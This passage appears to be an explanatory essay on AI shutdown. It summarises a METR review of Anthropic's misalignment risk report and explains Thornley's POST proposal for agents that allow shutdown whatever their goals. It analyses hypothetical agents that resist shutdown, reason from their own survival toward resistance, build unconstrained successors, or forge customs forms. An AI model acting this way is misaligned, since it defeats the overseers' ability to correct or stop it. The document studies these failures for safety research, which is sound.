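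In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with the AI company Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards, and found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

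### A theorem with no ethical term

If training can't reliably give an agent good goals, a designer could aim for something simpler. Thornley proposes restricting the structure of an agent's preferences so that the agent lets people shut it down, whatever its goals are. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, ending in shutdown. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

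Suppose a POST agent wants paperclips. If it will be shut down on Tuesday either way, it prefers more paperclips to fewer. But no number of paperclips makes it prefer being shut down on Wednesday to being shut down on Tuesday. Its preferences violate Completeness, so it is not an expected-value maximiser.

One might expect such an agent to resist shutdown at random. Thornley argues that it won't, because real choices are between gambles. Even if the agent allows shutdown, people might leave it running, and even if it resists, they might succeed. The argument then has four steps:

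1. With a few further conditions, POST implies that the agent also lacks a preference between gambles that have no possible lengths in common.
2. A competent agent that lacks a preference between several prizes will not pay to change the odds of getting each one. Someone with no favourite flavour of ice cream won't bribe the seller to fix a prize wheel.
3. Changing the probability of an early shutdown only changes the odds between lives of different lengths. The agent therefore won't pay for it, a property that Thornley calls Neutrality.
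4. Resisting shutdown uses resources. If it leaves the agent worse off at some lengths and no better off at any, the agent always allows shutdown instead. This step assumes that the agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one.

In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
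|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a POST agent that meets the other conditions allows it, because allowing it yields one more paperclip no matter when shutdown happens.

The circularity objection has much less force here. The payoff contains no reward for obedience, and the result holds even for an agent with a useless or harmful goal. POST alone would permit random resistance, so the second step adds something that wasn't in the definition. A more capable agent may lose less by resisting, but any loss is enough for the result if the conditions hold.

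The agent makes some poor decisions as a result. With further conditions, Thornley derives a rule for comparing gambles that cover the same set of lengths. The agent adds up its expected utility at each length and ignores how likely each length is. In the example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. Now suppose the agent can earn its user $1 today or $1.50 tomorrow, with a 1% chance that it will be shut down before tomorrow. Waiting is worth $1.485 on average. But if utility is measured in dollars, waiting scores 0 + 1.50 = 1.50 and taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent takes the $1. Designers can reduce such losses by training the agent to put less weight on the shorter length. A neutral agent also won't give anything up to prevent an accident whose only effect would be to shut it down.

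Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown uses up an agent's resources in almost all situations, but not all. For example, an agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its only off switch because that is the most convenient site. Providing several ways to shut the agent down would make such an accident much less likely to matter.

The case is harder if the agent treats its own survival as evidence. It might reason that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful enough to make ten paperclips. Allowing shutdown still gives more paperclips if shutdown comes early, but it no longer does if shutdown comes late, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley's rule for comparing gambles would favour resistance, by 10 to 4.

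Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a feeble attempt. In Thornley's example, such an attempt raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to just 10.01%. But the example doesn't rule out that an agent might also have a method that takes little effort and works well.

The agent might also build other agents that lack POST. Thornley expects it to copy itself instead, because a copy would inherit its preferences and training a different agent would be harder. To train an agent to have POST, designers would reward it less for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. Thornley and colleagues found that this works well in simple reinforcement learning agents.

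The theorem covers only shutdown. A POST agent that wants paperclips could forge customs forms to get more wire, and would have no reason to stop until someone noticed and switched it off.
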